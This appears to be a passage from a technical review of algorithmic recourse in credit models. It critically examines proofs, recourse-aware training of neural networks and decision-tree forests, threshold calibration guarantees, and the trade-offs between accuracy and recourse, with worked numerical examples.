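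The invented applicant with savings of 4,000 and three years of credit history is two points short. Suppose that saving another 1,000 and waiting another year each cost one unit. If she can change both, the least cost is $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$, which she achieves by saving 400 more and waiting 0.8 years. If she can change only her savings, the least cost is 2.

Ustun and colleagues took their bound to mean that, at least in the worst case, the cost of recourse falls when the actionable part of the score better matches who actually repays. The correct formula doesn't support this, because it contains no labels. For a given classifier, the cost depends on how far people fall short of approval and how much weight the model puts on things they can change. The formula can also understate the cost, because it assumes that people can change those things by any amount and in any direction.

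### People who cannot move

In Kothari and colleagues' example of 150 made-up borrowers, giving everyone recourse lowered accuracy from 68% to 60%. The counts for each group show where the loss comes from.

| Applied before | 60 or older | Repaid | Didn't repay | Where people can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 10 | Any other combination |
| No | Yes | 25 | 11 | Yes, yes |
| Yes | No | 25 | 12 | Yes, yes |
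| Yes | Yes | 15 | 27 | Nowhere |

The most accurate model denies only the last group and makes $10 + 11 + 12 + 15 = 48$ errors. Approving that group as well replaces 15 wrongful denials with 27 wrongful approvals, which brings the total to 60.

Everyone else can reach the last group, so a model that approved *only* that group would also give everyone recourse. A first-time applicant over 60, for example, could qualify just by applying again. But the model would make 102 errors, including denying 75 people who would have repaid, so guaranteeing recourse for everyone isn't enough to make a model sensible.

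Whatever the model and data, if a person can't change any feature the model uses, guaranteeing them recourse means approving them outright, however likely they are to default. A lender that won't do that has to use different features or give up the guarantee for those people.

### When the guarantee costs nothing

Kothari and colleagues point out that, for people who can change their features, the model only has to approve some combination of values they can reach, and can still reject their current one. If features take a limited number of values and the model can treat each combination separately, the most accurate model approves every combination at which most people repay. If everyone can reach one of those combinations, that model already gives everyone recourse without losing accuracy.

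A small change to the 150-person example would give everyone recourse. Suppose the record of an earlier application expired after a year and the counts stayed the same. The 42 people in the last group could then wait and move to the second group, where 25 of 36 repay. The most accurate model would still deny them at first and would still be 68% accurate.

Ustun and colleagues found something similar with real data when they trained nine versions of a logistic regression on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, varying only a setting that controls how many features the model drops. Test error barely changed, but only some versions gave everyone in the training data recourse. They traced the problem to a feature that recorded whether a person had *ever* defaulted, and suggested replacing it with one for recent defaults only.

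Kothari and colleagues give another reason to doubt that access has to be costly. Lenders only learn whether people repay by lending to them, so someone who can't change a denial never gets a chance to show that they would have repaid. Kothari and colleagues cite an estimate of 26 million "credit invisibles" in the United States, people whose creditworthiness lenders don't know. This makes the cost of a guarantee uncertain but doesn't make it zero, because people without records could also repay less often than lenders expect.

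### A guarantee from the false negative rate

Sometimes a model's error rate is enough to prove that a person has recourse. The *false negative rate* is the share of would-be repayers whom the model denies, or one minus recall. Kothari and colleagues prove that any model must give a person with features $x$ recourse if

$$\text{false negative rate} < \frac{\text{repayers whose features lie in the person's reachable set}}{\text{all repayers in the dataset}}.$$

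Suppose a dataset contains 100 people who repaid, and 12 of them have features that a certain applicant could attain. A model that gives her no recourse must deny all 12, so its false negative rate is at least 12%. Any model with a lower rate must therefore approve at least one of the 12, and the applicant can get approved by attaining that person's features.

The theorem applies to any kind of model. It also works with an incomplete list of the points a person can reach, because one approved point is enough. The example of the 150 borrowers shows that the limit can't be any looser. The group that can't move contains 15 of the 90 repayers, or 16.7%. The most accurate model denies exactly those 15, so its false negative rate equals the limit and the theorem doesn't guarantee recourse for the group. A model that denied fewer than 15 repayers would have to approve the group.

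A high false negative rate doesn't prove that anyone lacks recourse, since the repayers who are denied may all have recourse. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a low false negative rate, because when repayers are rare, a model that denies everyone is highly accurate but has a false negative rate of 100%.

The main practical limit is the data. For the theorem to cover everyone, the false negative rate has to be below the smallest share of repayers in anyone's reachable set. With many detailed features, some people's reachable sets may contain no known repayers, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee them recourse.

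### Models that learn from examples in the prompt

Some newer models use *in-context learning*, which means they predict a new case's label from labelled examples supplied with it, without being trained on the lender's records. If the lender changes the examples, the decision rule changes without retraining. For such models, Dong, Zhang and colleagues state in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) that one actionable feature gives everyone recourse if feature values have no limits, but that an immutable feature can leave some people without recourse when values are limited.

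These sound like results about a much wider class of models, but the proofs cover only a linear one. They use a simplified model studied by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. It has a single layer of self-attention, the operation with which language models weigh parts of their input against each other. Zhang and colleagues removed the softmax, the non-linear step that turns those weights into shares adding up to one. They trained the model on examples whose labels were themselves weighted sums of the features. After training, its score for a new applicant is

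$$g(x) = x \cdot v, \qquad v = \Gamma^{-1} S w,$$

where $w$ holds the true weights behind the labels, $S$ describes how the features vary among the examples in the prompt, and $\Gamma$ is a matrix fixed by training. None of these depends on the applicant, so for a given set of examples the score is linear in the applicant's features. Both proofs repeat those of Ustun and colleagues with $v$ in place of $w$, and nothing replaces linearity. With the softmax restored, raising a feature might at some point stop raising the score, so the first proof would fail.

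Even in the simplified model, the examples in the prompt can change what an applicant has to do. Suppose the true weights are 1 and 1, and the prompt contains one example with features 2 and $-1$, which therefore has a label of 1. If the features in training were uncorrelated and varied equally, $v$ is proportional to $(2, -1)$. The second weight has the wrong sign, so an applicant would have to lower the second feature, even though the true weights favor raising it. As the prompts get longer, both in training and in use, $v$ approaches the true weights, and Dong and colleagues show that the best action approaches the one for an ordinary linear model.

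For realistic models, they offer experiments instead of proofs. With 32 examples in the prompt, their search found a successful action for everyone tested on credit, reoffending and diabetes data under TabPFN-2.5, a neural network built for tables. Under the language model GPT-4o, it succeeded for only 71% of people on the diabetes data. These rates could be too low, because the search wasn't exhaustive, or too high, because it enforced only simple constraints, such as keeping immutable features fixed.

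## Training neural networks so that denied people have recourse

Checking a linear classifier for recourse is easy because each feature adds a fixed amount to the score. A neural network passes the features through several non-linear layers, so the effect of extra savings can depend on everything else in the application. A lender can't use a simple sum to identify who has recourse, and so has to encourage recourse during training and measure it afterwards. Ross and colleagues devised the first method for doing this. They released it in 2020 and presented it in 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

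The method first trains the network so that more people can reach a high score, then sets the approval threshold low enough that nearly everyone can reach it.

### Adversarial training

The first stage adapts *adversarial training*, a way of making networks harder to fool. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs with small, deliberately worst-case changes that lead a model to give a wrong answer with high confidence. Adversarial training searches for the worst change to each training example and adds the changed example to the loss:

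$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(g(x), y) + \lambda \max_{a \in S} \ell(g(x + a), y)\Big].$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's weights, $\ell$ for the loss, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data, and $S$ for a set of small changes. The number $\lambda$ controls how much the second term counts. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes such problems as a maximisation inside a minimisation. An attacker picks the change that raises the loss most, and training adjusts the weights to keep the resulting loss low.

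This kind of robustness usually reduces accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. The adversarially trained classifiers were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture, depending on the benchmark.

### Reversing the objective

A denied applicant is in the attacker's position, because she wants a change to her features that will change the model's answer. The lender wants her to succeed, so Ross and colleagues reversed the second term:

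$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(g(x), y) + \lambda \min_{a \in A(x)} \ell(g(x + a), 1)\Big].$$

A minimum has replaced the maximum, and 1, the label for approval, has replaced the true label $y$. The second term is small if some permitted action gives the person a high score. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

The second term covers everyone in the training data, including people who defaulted. For a defaulter, training on the first term pushes down the score at her present features, while training on the second pushes up the score at the features she could reach. A network can do both if those two points are far enough apart. If the action set allows little movement, the terms conflict, and a larger $\lambda$ leads to more wrongful approvals.

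The label is also 1 whether or not the action would make anyone more likely to repay, so the training objective does not favor improvement over gaming.

### One training step

Finding the best action exactly for every person at every step would be slow. Ross and colleagues replace the loss with a straight-line approximation around the person's present features:

$$\ell(g(x+a), 1) \approx \ell(g(x), 1) + \nabla_x \ell(g(x), 1) \cdot a.$$

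The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ lists how quickly the loss changes as each feature changes. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the action, so the best action is the one that minimises $\nabla_x \ell \cdot a$. If the limits on actions are also linear, such as "savings can rise by at most this much", this is a *linear program*, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly. The network then takes a small step that lowers the combined loss, treating the chosen action $a^*$ as fixed:

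$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w \big[\ell(g(x), y) + \lambda \, \ell(g(x + a^*), 1)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. (The paper prints a plus sign here, which would raise the loss.)

A hypothetical one-layer model computes $s = 0.5 \times \text{savings} + 1 \times \text{age} + b$, with $b = 0$ at first, and turns this into a score $g = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Both features are measured in standard deviations from the average. One person in the training data, who defaulted, is at $-1$ on both, so her score is 0.18. She can raise her savings by up to 0.75 but can't change her age. The loss is $-\log g$ for label 1 and $-\log(1-g)$ for label 0.

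1. More savings would raise her score, so the linear program chooses the full increase of 0.75. Her score after that action is 0.25.
2. The ordinary loss calls for a lower score at her present features, because she defaulted.
3. The recourse loss calls for a higher score after she saves more.
4. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and a step size of 0.1, the weight on savings goes from 0.500 to 0.503, the weight on age from 1.000 to 0.958, and $b$ from 0 to 0.042.

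The lender wants the lower weight on age, since the model now relies less on something she can't change. But $b$ also went up, which raises every applicant's score. Her own score before she takes any action rises from 0.182 to 0.195, even though she defaulted. So training for recourse can also make a model more lenient, and the experiments include an extreme case.

### Setting the threshold

The first stage makes recourse more common without ensuring any particular rate. For the second stage, the lender needs a calibration sample of people whose records it didn't use in training. It then sets the threshold in four steps:

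1. For each person in the sample, search for the best action and record the score they would have after taking it.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. Work out the number of people, $k$, who may fall short.
4. Set the threshold at the score in position $k + 1$, so that only $k$ people fall short.

The rule for $k$ comes from Park, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*. For a sample of $n$ people, $k$ is the largest number that satisfies

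$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} \epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{n-i} < \alpha.$$

The left-hand side is the chance of at most $k$ failures among $n$ people if each fails with probability $\epsilon$. With 500 people and both $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ at 0.05, the sum is 0.0343 for $k = 16$ and 0.0559 for $k = 17$. So 16 people may fall short, and the threshold is the 17th-lowest score.

To see why this works, let $t$ be the threshold at which exactly 5% of the whole population would fall short. The lender's threshold is too high only if it is above $t$, which requires at most 16 of the 500 people to score below $t$. The expected number is 25, and the chance of 16 or fewer is 3.4%, which is within the 5% allowed.

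The lender therefore needs a success rate of 96.8% in the sample to claim 95% in the population. With smaller samples, the margin is wider. A sample of 100 people allows only one failure, and with fewer than 59 people, even a perfect result isn't enough. But the exact rule requires far fewer people than the general-purpose bound that Park and colleagues consider first, under which the lender would need about 5,900 people to make the same claim, even with no failures.

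If the search misses an action that exists, the procedure errs on the safe side by counting the person as a failure, which pushes the threshold down. Any lower threshold also satisfies the guarantee, so the lender can choose the most accurate one below the limit.

The risk is higher if a lender calibrates ten models on the same sample and deploys the one that looks best. Each model's threshold has up to a 5% chance of being too high, and the lender may pick a model whose threshold is. One remedy is to divide $\alpha$ by ten, which reduces the permitted failures among 500 people from 16 to 12.

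### The experiments

Ross and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 100 units each on four datasets:

- *Adult* contains 1994 US census records for about 32,500 people. The favourable label is an income above $50,000, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The actions are raising one's education level and changing one's weekly working hours.
- *COMPAS* covers about 6,000 criminal defendants. The label is high or low risk of reoffending according to COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, so accuracy here means agreement with another model. The only actionable feature is the number of prior crimes.
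- *Bail* covers about 8,000 people with a high or low risk of reoffending. They can raise their education level or change their number of prison rule violations. (The paper describes these as bail outcomes from 1990 to 2009, but the source it cites is a 1988 report on reoffending in North Carolina.)
- *German credit* has about 1,000 applicants with high or low credit risk. The actionable features are age and the credit the bank has given.

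They rescaled each continuous feature to a standard deviation of 1, then capped changes at 0.75. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 and chose 0.8 as the best compromise between F1 and recourse. The results are averages over three random splits of the data, with 500 people in each test set, or 100 for German credit. In each pair below, the first figure is for an ordinary network and the second is for one trained for recourse.

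| | Recourse rate among the denied | Recourse rate among all | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.210 → 0.496 | 0.461 → 0.661 | 0.830 → 0.787 | 0.621 → 0.555 | 0.799 → 0.752 | 0.697 → 0.636 |
| COMPAS | 0.579 → 1.000 | 0.883 → 1.000 | 0.667 → 0.565 | 0.655 → 0.561 | 0.850 → 0.991 | 0.739 → 0.717 |
| Bail | 0.317 → 1.000 | 0.970 → 1.000 | 0.643 → 0.629 | 0.646 → 0.644 | 0.968 → 0.930 | 0.775 → 0.760 |
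| German credit | 0.804 → 0.864 | 0.890 → 0.920 | 0.600 → 0.527 | 0.364 → 0.317 | 0.583 → 0.638 | 0.447 → 0.419 |

These recourse rates come from *gradient descent*, a search that improves an action in many small steps. The linear program used in training is much faster because it takes a single step, but it found recourse for only 0.7% of the people whom the ordinary Adult network denied. With the recourse-trained network, it found recourse for 49.8%, slightly more than gradient descent did. That makes sense because the training rewards the network for responding to exactly the actions that the linear program produces.

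A third search tool gave the opposite result. It fits a linear model to the network around each person and applies the integer program of Ustun and colleagues. With recourse training, its success rate among denied people fell from 22.0% to 5.3% on the Adult dataset, and it also fell on the other three. Ross and colleagues think that recourse training makes the network less linear, which makes the linear fit worse. An auditor who used only this tool would wrongly conclude that the training had reduced recourse.

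### The cost in accuracy

Ross and colleagues' method reduced accuracy on all four datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on bail, 4.3 on Adult, 7.3 on German credit and 10.2 on COMPAS. F1 also fell on all four, by between 1.5 and 6.1 points. These results contradict the claim, made in the abstract on the conference website and in the paper's conclusion, that the method guarantees recourse "without sacrificing accuracy". The abstract in the published paper leaves that phrase out.

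The COMPAS result is worse than it looks. Precision $P$, recall $R$ and accuracy $A$ together determine the share of people with the favourable label:

$$\pi = \frac{1 - A}{1 + R/P - 2R}.$$

For COMPAS this gives about 55.5%, which is also the accuracy of a model that approves everyone. The recourse-trained network was right 56.5% of the time. The share of people the network approves, $R\pi/P$, rose from about 72% to about 98%, so it came close to the trivial solution of giving everyone recourse by denying nobody.

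The perfect recourse rate among the denied is therefore based on very few people. If the network denies 2% of a 500-person test set, each split has about ten denied people.

Part of the reason may be that, for these results, Ross and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised F1. When most people have the favourable label, approving everyone already gives a high F1, so denying some people can raise it only a little.

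The Adult dataset provides much better evidence for the method. Both networks approve roughly a third of people, so greater leniency explains little of the increase in recourse. For every 100 people, the ordinary network denies about 68, of whom 14 have recourse. The recourse-trained network denies about the same number, of whom about 33 have recourse, but it makes about four more errors. Many lenders would consider that a large loss of accuracy, though the gain in recourse is real. The search still found no recourse for about half of the people this network denied.

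### Accuracy with the guarantee in force

None of those results used the second stage. Ross and colleagues then set the thresholds to guarantee that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of people are approved or have recourse. All the models met the target on the test data, with rates between 97.2% and 100%. The table compares their F1 scores with $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, the F1 score of a model that approves everyone.

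| F1 | Adult | COMPAS | Bail | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving everyone | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary network, no guarantee | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.775 | 0.447 |
| Ordinary network, with guarantee | 0.400 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.442 |
| Recourse-trained network, with guarantee | 0.526 | 0.721 | 0.776 | 0.457 |

On the three datasets other than Adult, every model's F1 score is within about 0.03 of the score from approving everyone, including that of the ordinary network with no guarantee. Ross and colleagues present it as a success that the guarantee appears to lower F1 very little on these datasets. But F1 can hardly fall from such a low starting point, so these results can't show whether the guarantee does little harm to performance. They also provide no evidence that recourse training helps, because ordinary networks with a lower threshold do about equally well.

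On Adult, guaranteeing recourse lowers the ordinary network's F1 to the level of approving everyone. Recourse training raises F1 to 0.526, still far below the 0.697 that the ordinary network scores without a guarantee. With a weaker guarantee, covering 75% of people with 75% confidence ($\epsilon = \alpha = 0.25$), the recourse-trained network scores 0.613.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to the ordinary network. The thresholds in the table depend on the fast one-step search, which misses most of the recourse that the ordinary network provides, so the ordinary network's threshold could be lower than necessary. Ross and colleagues report similar trends with the slower search, though, so the choice of search probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

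### What 95% means for a denied person

Because approved people count as successes, what the guarantee offers a denied person depends on the approval rate $p$. The lowest recourse rate among the denied that still meets a 95% target is

$$\frac{0.95 - p}{1 - p}$$

when $p$ is below 0.95, and zero otherwise. If the model approves a third of people, as on Adult, at least 92.5% of the denied must have recourse. At an approval rate of 80% the minimum is 75%, and at 90% it is half.

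So the same guarantee is strong when a lender rejects most applicants and nearly empty when it rejects few. A regulator who cared about rejected applicants would have to set a target for them separately. The guarantee also doesn't limit who the excluded 5% are, and they could all belong to one group. (When Ross and colleagues compared white and non-white people, recourse training didn't widen the gap between them.)

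The lender can also meet the target by lowering its threshold and approving more people, but it pays for that in defaults.

### New applicants and new models

The 95% figure holds only while new applicants resemble the calibration sample. If a recession cuts everyone's income, more people will fall short of the threshold. A larger sample doesn't help, because it would still come from the old population.

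Lenders also replace their models, and Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that regular updates can make earlier recourse recommendations ineffective. The guarantee covers a single model, so an applicant who spends a year working towards its threshold has no assurance of qualifying under the model in use when she reapplies. The lender can calibrate the replacement on fresh data, but that only gives people recourse starting from their circumstances at that time.

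### Actions that people can't take

Even with a stable model and population, the recourse rates depend on the action sets, and those in the experiments are generous. On COMPAS, the only action is to reduce the number of prior crimes. In one of the paper's examples, a defendant with two prior crimes is told to have 1.333 fewer, which is impossible because the number of crimes must be whole. Ross and colleagues argue that people can change such features by waiting and applying again. That could work if the model counted only recent offences, but waiting doesn't reduce a lifetime total.

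If defendants can't reduce that number, the action set has no actions left that they can take, and nobody whom the COMPAS network denies has recourse. The network would still meet a 95% recourse target, because it approves about 98% of people.

The German credit networks treat age as actionable, as long as it only increases. This is unreasonable even with the cap of 0.75 standard deviations. If ages have a standard deviation of ten years, an applicant could have to wait seven and a half years for a loan. In an example from the Adult dataset, someone must work 2.9 more hours a week and raise their education level by 1.397. The extra hours are realistic, but education levels are whole numbers, and rounding the increase up to two might exceed the cap.

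These problems come from the data and settings more than from the training method, which can work with any limits that a linear program can handle. A lender could hold age and prior crimes constant and set a realistic limit on waiting. Recourse rates would then fall below the published ones, and accuracy could drop further, since the network would have fewer ways to satisfy the second term. Whole-number features are a harder problem because a linear program can't require values to be whole numbers, so a realistic version would need a slower search or a different method.

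### Real change or a weakness in the model

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, describe the method of Ross and colleagues as deliberately making models susceptible to adversarial examples that lead to the favourable class. This description is fair, and it raises the question of whether a person who carries out an action has become a better borrower or has reached a point where the network gives high scores for no good reason. Altmeyer and colleagues cite earlier work that defines adversarial examples as the counterfactuals for which the model's new answer is wrong. On that definition, whether an approval after an action is recourse or an exploited weakness depends on whether the person then repays. Their own later method trains networks to resist adversarial examples while making useful counterfactuals easier to reach.

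Ross and colleagues recognised the problem but couldn't test it directly, because nobody knows whether the people in the data would have repaid after taking the suggested actions. They ran several indirect checks instead.

The first check used an algorithm that searches for recourse with a *structural causal model*, a set of equations for how a change in one feature alters the others. Such a model was available only for German credit. Over 20 random splits, the algorithm found recourse for more of the denied people as $\lambda$ increased. This is encouraging because it means that at least some of the new paths don't depend on changing features in impossible combinations. But the two actions were getting older and changing the credit from the bank, and the check doesn't show that either makes people more likely to repay.

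The second check tested whether the suggested actions led to plausible records. If an action leads to a combination of features that real people never have, the network's score for that combination is little more than a guess. Ross and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to tell real records from records altered by the suggested actions. The classifiers' accuracy was between 47% and 56%, about chance, so the altered records looked ordinary.

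That result offers limited reassurance because the test may have been too weak. Real records contain whole numbers of prior crimes, so a sensitive classifier should have detected values like 0.667, yet the best accuracy on COMPAS was 56%. The altered records also differed from real ones by small changes to one or two features, which would be hard to detect whether or not the changes made sense.

The third check was robustness. People rarely follow advice exactly, so Ross and colleagues added small random errors to each action and checked whether it still led to approval. On Adult, every action found for the ordinary network still worked, but 13.5% of those found for the recourse-trained network failed. An applicant under the recourse-trained Adult network would therefore be wise to do somewhat more than the minimum. On COMPAS and bail, every action worked for both networks. The results for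 German credit depended on the search method.

They also added the same errors to people's original features to see how easily decisions flipped by accident. The share that flipped rose from 2.4% to 7.4% on Adult and from 3.0% to 8.0% on German credit, and fell slightly on the other two datasets. The rate roughly tripled in both cases where it rose, although Ross and colleagues call the increases small, which they are in percentage points. The improvement on COMPAS is unimpressive because the network approves nearly everyone. All these robustness results come from one split of the data, so the smaller differences may be noise.

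A final experiment best illustrates the risk. To show that the method isn't limited to tables of numbers, Ross and colleagues trained a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The permitted action was to replace one noun or adjective with its antonym. After recourse training, a suitable swap changed 95.0% of the negative classifications to positive, up from 23.9%, while accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 86.2%.

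This result is impressive as a demonstration that the training works, but replacing one word seldom turns a bad review into a good one. In the paper's example, a complaint that *Solaris* has no "emotional pulse" becomes a complaint that it has no "unexcited pulse", which is still negative. A classifier that changes its prediction after such an edit has become easy to game. A loan model could have the same fault, and its recourse rate would include such changes as successes.

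## Training decision trees and forests, and other training objectives

The method of Ross and colleagues needs a model whose score changes smoothly as training adjusts its weights, and a decision tree's score doesn't. A tree applies a series of tests to each applicant, such as whether their income is at most $50,000, until they reach a *leaf*, which gives the decision. Moving that threshold to $50,001 usually sends nobody in the data to a different leaf, so the loss stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent has no direction in which to move the threshold.

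Lenders have good reason to use trees anyway, because tree-based models do well on *tabular data* (records arranged in rows and columns, such as credit files). Hossain and colleagues still describe one kind, gradient-boosted trees, as the dominant type of model for such data. Kanamori and colleagues therefore designed a training method for trees called RACT, for "recourse-aware classification tree".

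### Choosing each split

The two example trees described earlier deny the same applicant, but only one lets her get the loan by reducing her existing loans. If the two trees are equally accurate, nothing in ordinary training favors that one.

RACT tries to minimise errors while leaving at most a share $\delta$ of people without an action inside the cost budget. Finding the best possible tree is very hard even without that limit, so standard software grows a tree greedily. It starts with everyone in one leaf, picks the split that most improves the tree, and repeats this in each new leaf. RACT does the same but scores each split by

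$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{share of people without recourse}.$$

Suppose a leaf holds all ten people in the dataset. Splitting on age makes one error but leaves four people without recourse. Splitting on savings makes two errors and leaves one person without recourse. With $\lambda = 0$, the scores are 0.1 for age and 0.2 for savings, so the algorithm picks age. With $\lambda = 1$, they are 0.5 and 0.3, so it picks savings.

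Each split creates two leaves, and the algorithm tries all four ways of labelling them "approve" or "deny". To score each labelling, it counts the people who have no approving leaf within reach elsewhere in the tree, and how many of them could reach each new leaf. The algorithm sorts people by savings and raises the threshold step by step, which avoids a slow recount at every threshold. As the threshold rises, the group that can get below it only grows and the group that can get above it only shrinks, so the algorithm only has to update two running counts. With $N$ people and $D$ features, finding the best split takes time proportional to $D \times N$, the same as in ordinary tree growing.

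That figure excludes the time needed to work out which thresholds each person can cross. The algorithm does this before growing the tree, and it can take time proportional to $D \times N^2$. Kanamori and colleagues found that growing the tree often took longer than this step in practice.

The shortcut also depends on defining cost as the largest percentile shift in any one feature, which lets the algorithm check each feature separately. If the costs of changing each feature are added together, a larger change in income leaves less room to change debt, so the features can't be checked separately. Hossain and colleagues have since developed a training method for boosted trees that handles additive costs exactly.

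### Relabelling the leaves

The penalty makes recourse more common but doesn't ensure that the finished tree meets the limit $\delta$. RACT therefore has another step, which changes some leaves from "deny" to "approve" without moving the splits.

Changing a leaf from denial to approval can add errors, but it gives recourse to people who are in that leaf or can reach it. If a leaf holds 8 people who defaulted and 6 who repaid, denying them all makes 6 errors and approving them all makes 8, so the change adds 2 errors. The task is to bring enough people within reach of an approving leaf while adding the fewest errors. This is a version of the *set cover* problem, in which each set has a weight (here, the added errors) and one picks sets that together cover enough items at the lowest total weight.

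No known fast method always solves this problem exactly, so RACT repeatedly changes the leaf that gives recourse to the most additional people per added error. Suppose 40 of 200 people lack recourse and the lender will accept at most 20 without it. Changing leaf A would give recourse to 15 of the 40 and add 2 errors, while changing leaf B would give it to 30 and add 10 errors. RACT changes A first because it helps 7.5 people per error, compared with 3 for B. That leaves 25 people without recourse, so RACT must also change B, for a total of 12 errors, although changing B alone would have met the target with 10.

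The greedy method adds at most $2H(N) + 3$ times the minimum number of errors, where $H(N) = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}$. This bound is weak, since the factor is about 22.6 for 10,000 people. The minimum also covers only relabellings of the same tree, and a different tree might do much better.

Relabelling ensures that the limit holds for the people in the training data. For new applicants, Kanamori and colleagues add a safety margin. They show that, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, the share of the population without recourse exceeds the share in the sample by no more than

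$$\sqrt{\frac{m \ln 2 - \ln \alpha}{2N}},$$

where $m$ is the number of leaves that could be relabelled. With 9,000 people, 50 such leaves and $\alpha = 0.05$, the margin is 4.6 percentage points. With 1,000 leaves it is 19.7 points, which would make most targets useless.

The proof also has a gap. It works only if the set of possible trees is fixed before anyone looks at the sample, but RACT uses that same sample to choose the splits, so the true margin could be larger. A lender could fix this by growing the tree on one group of past applicants and relabelling it on another.

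### Forests

A *random forest* takes a majority vote of many trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. It is usually more accurate than a single tree. Kanamori and colleagues extend their method to forests by using the penalised splits in every tree. They don't relabel the leaves, so the forest doesn't have to meet a limit $\delta$.

Recourse under each tree doesn't guarantee recourse under the forest. Suppose one tree approves people with at most two credit cards, another approves people with exactly three, and a third approves people with four or more. An applicant who can choose any number of cards can satisfy any one tree but never two at once, so the majority vote always rejects her.

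Kanamori and colleagues compared forests trained with RACT with ordinary forests and with forests that use only changeable features. They used four datasets: home-equity loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO, the COMPAS records, the credit-card records that Ustun and colleagues had used, and the Bail records. Each forest had 200 trees, and the cost budget was 30 percentile points.

The most reliable figures come from an exact search for actions on 500 denied people per dataset, with a limit of 60 seconds per person. The first three columns of results give the recourse rate among denied people.

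| Dataset | Ordinary forest | Changeable features only | RACT forest | Training time, ordinary → RACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 23.4% | 13.2% | 89.6% | 42.1 → 48.1 s |
| COMPAS | 74.8% | 79.0% | 93.8% | 2.3 → 2.1 s |
| Credit card | 70.4% | nobody denied | 97.6% | 292.5 → 277.4 s |
| Bail | 7.6% | 25.0% | 72.4% | 24.8 → 23.0 s |

These large gains took almost no extra computing time. Actions also required smaller changes. On Bail, the average change fell from 73 percentile points to 24, and on the other datasets it fell by about half.

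Models that use only changeable features provably give everyone recourse, but the proof sets no limit on its cost. With a budget of 30 points, the forest trained on only the changeable features in FICO gave recourse to even fewer denied people than the ordinary forest did. The corresponding forest for the credit-card data approved everyone.

Kanamori and colleagues describe RACT's accuracy as comparable to the baselines on almost all the datasets, but they show it only in charts, so the exact difference is hard to judge. They also don't report how many people each forest approves. Some of the improvement in recourse could come from approving people who previously had no recourse, which removes them from the denied group.

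The action sets are also permissive. On FICO, people can change the worst delinquency ever recorded in their file. On COMPAS, defendants can again reduce their number of prior offences, and also change a felony charge to a misdemeanour.

As a partial check, the researchers estimated from the data how changes in one feature affect others, then searched again under those constraints with a faster, less thorough method. The success rate for RACT forests ranged from 53.9% on Bail to 96.4% on the credit-card data. Ordinary forests had a lower rate on every dataset, ranging from 17.4% to 66.9%.

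### Tuning the trade-off

Raising $\lambda$ generally increased recourse but made the forests worse at ranking good outcomes above bad ones. The researchers had to find a useful range of $\lambda$ separately for each dataset. They tried values from 0.2 to 1 on FICO and the credit-card data, and from 0.02 to 0.1 on the other two datasets. They chose the final settings after comparing results across the range, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

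For single trees, they tried values of $\delta$ from 0.2 to 0.4 and settled on 0.3 every time. That allows 30% of people to have no recourse, compared with 5% in the main experiments of Ross and colleagues. Lowering $\delta$ makes the requirement stricter. (One sentence in the appendix has this the wrong way round.)

When the researchers set $\lambda$ to zero and relied on relabelling alone instead of better splits, accuracy was significantly worse on FICO and Bail. In an ordinary tree, the only leaf that people can reach may contain mostly applicants who default, and approving everyone in it lowers accuracy.

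### Boosted trees and a requested rate

*Gradient boosting* builds trees one after another, each correcting the scores from the earlier ones. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, not the thresholds, so it works even though trees aren't smooth. In 2025, Kanamori, Kobayashi and Takagi added a recourse loss to this procedure, with a weight that sets how much recourse counts.

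Hossain and colleagues found that this weight is hard to use. The recourse rate among the denied jumps abruptly over a narrow range of weights, and the range differs between datasets. They also prove that training with a fixed weight can only ever produce some of the best available models. A made-up choice between three models shows why:

| Model | Error rate | Share without recourse |
|---|---|---|
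| A | 10% | 40% |
| B | 14% | 25% |
| C | 16% | 5% |

A lender willing to leave 25% of people without recourse should choose B. But if training minimises the error rate plus a weight times the share without recourse, it selects A when the weight is below about 0.17 and C when it is higher, and never B. As the weight rises, the share without recourse drops from 40% straight to 5%, so to meet its target the lender has to use C, which makes more errors than B.

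According to Hossain and colleagues, another weakness of the earlier method is that during training it treats every rejected person as having no recourse, so it can't identify whose recourse it is creating. It also gives no guarantees for new applicants.

Their own method, CERBO, lets the lender request a recourse rate. During training, it keeps adjusting the weight to bring the recourse rate in the training data to that level. It then tests the candidate models on held-out records and keeps the most accurate one whose Clopper–Pearson lower bound is at or above the requested rate. This bound is the lowest true rate reasonably compatible with the sample. If a lender tests a single model on 300 denied people and wants to claim a rate of 70% with 95% confidence, at least 224 of them, or 74.7%, must have recourse.

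### Training for people who respond to the model

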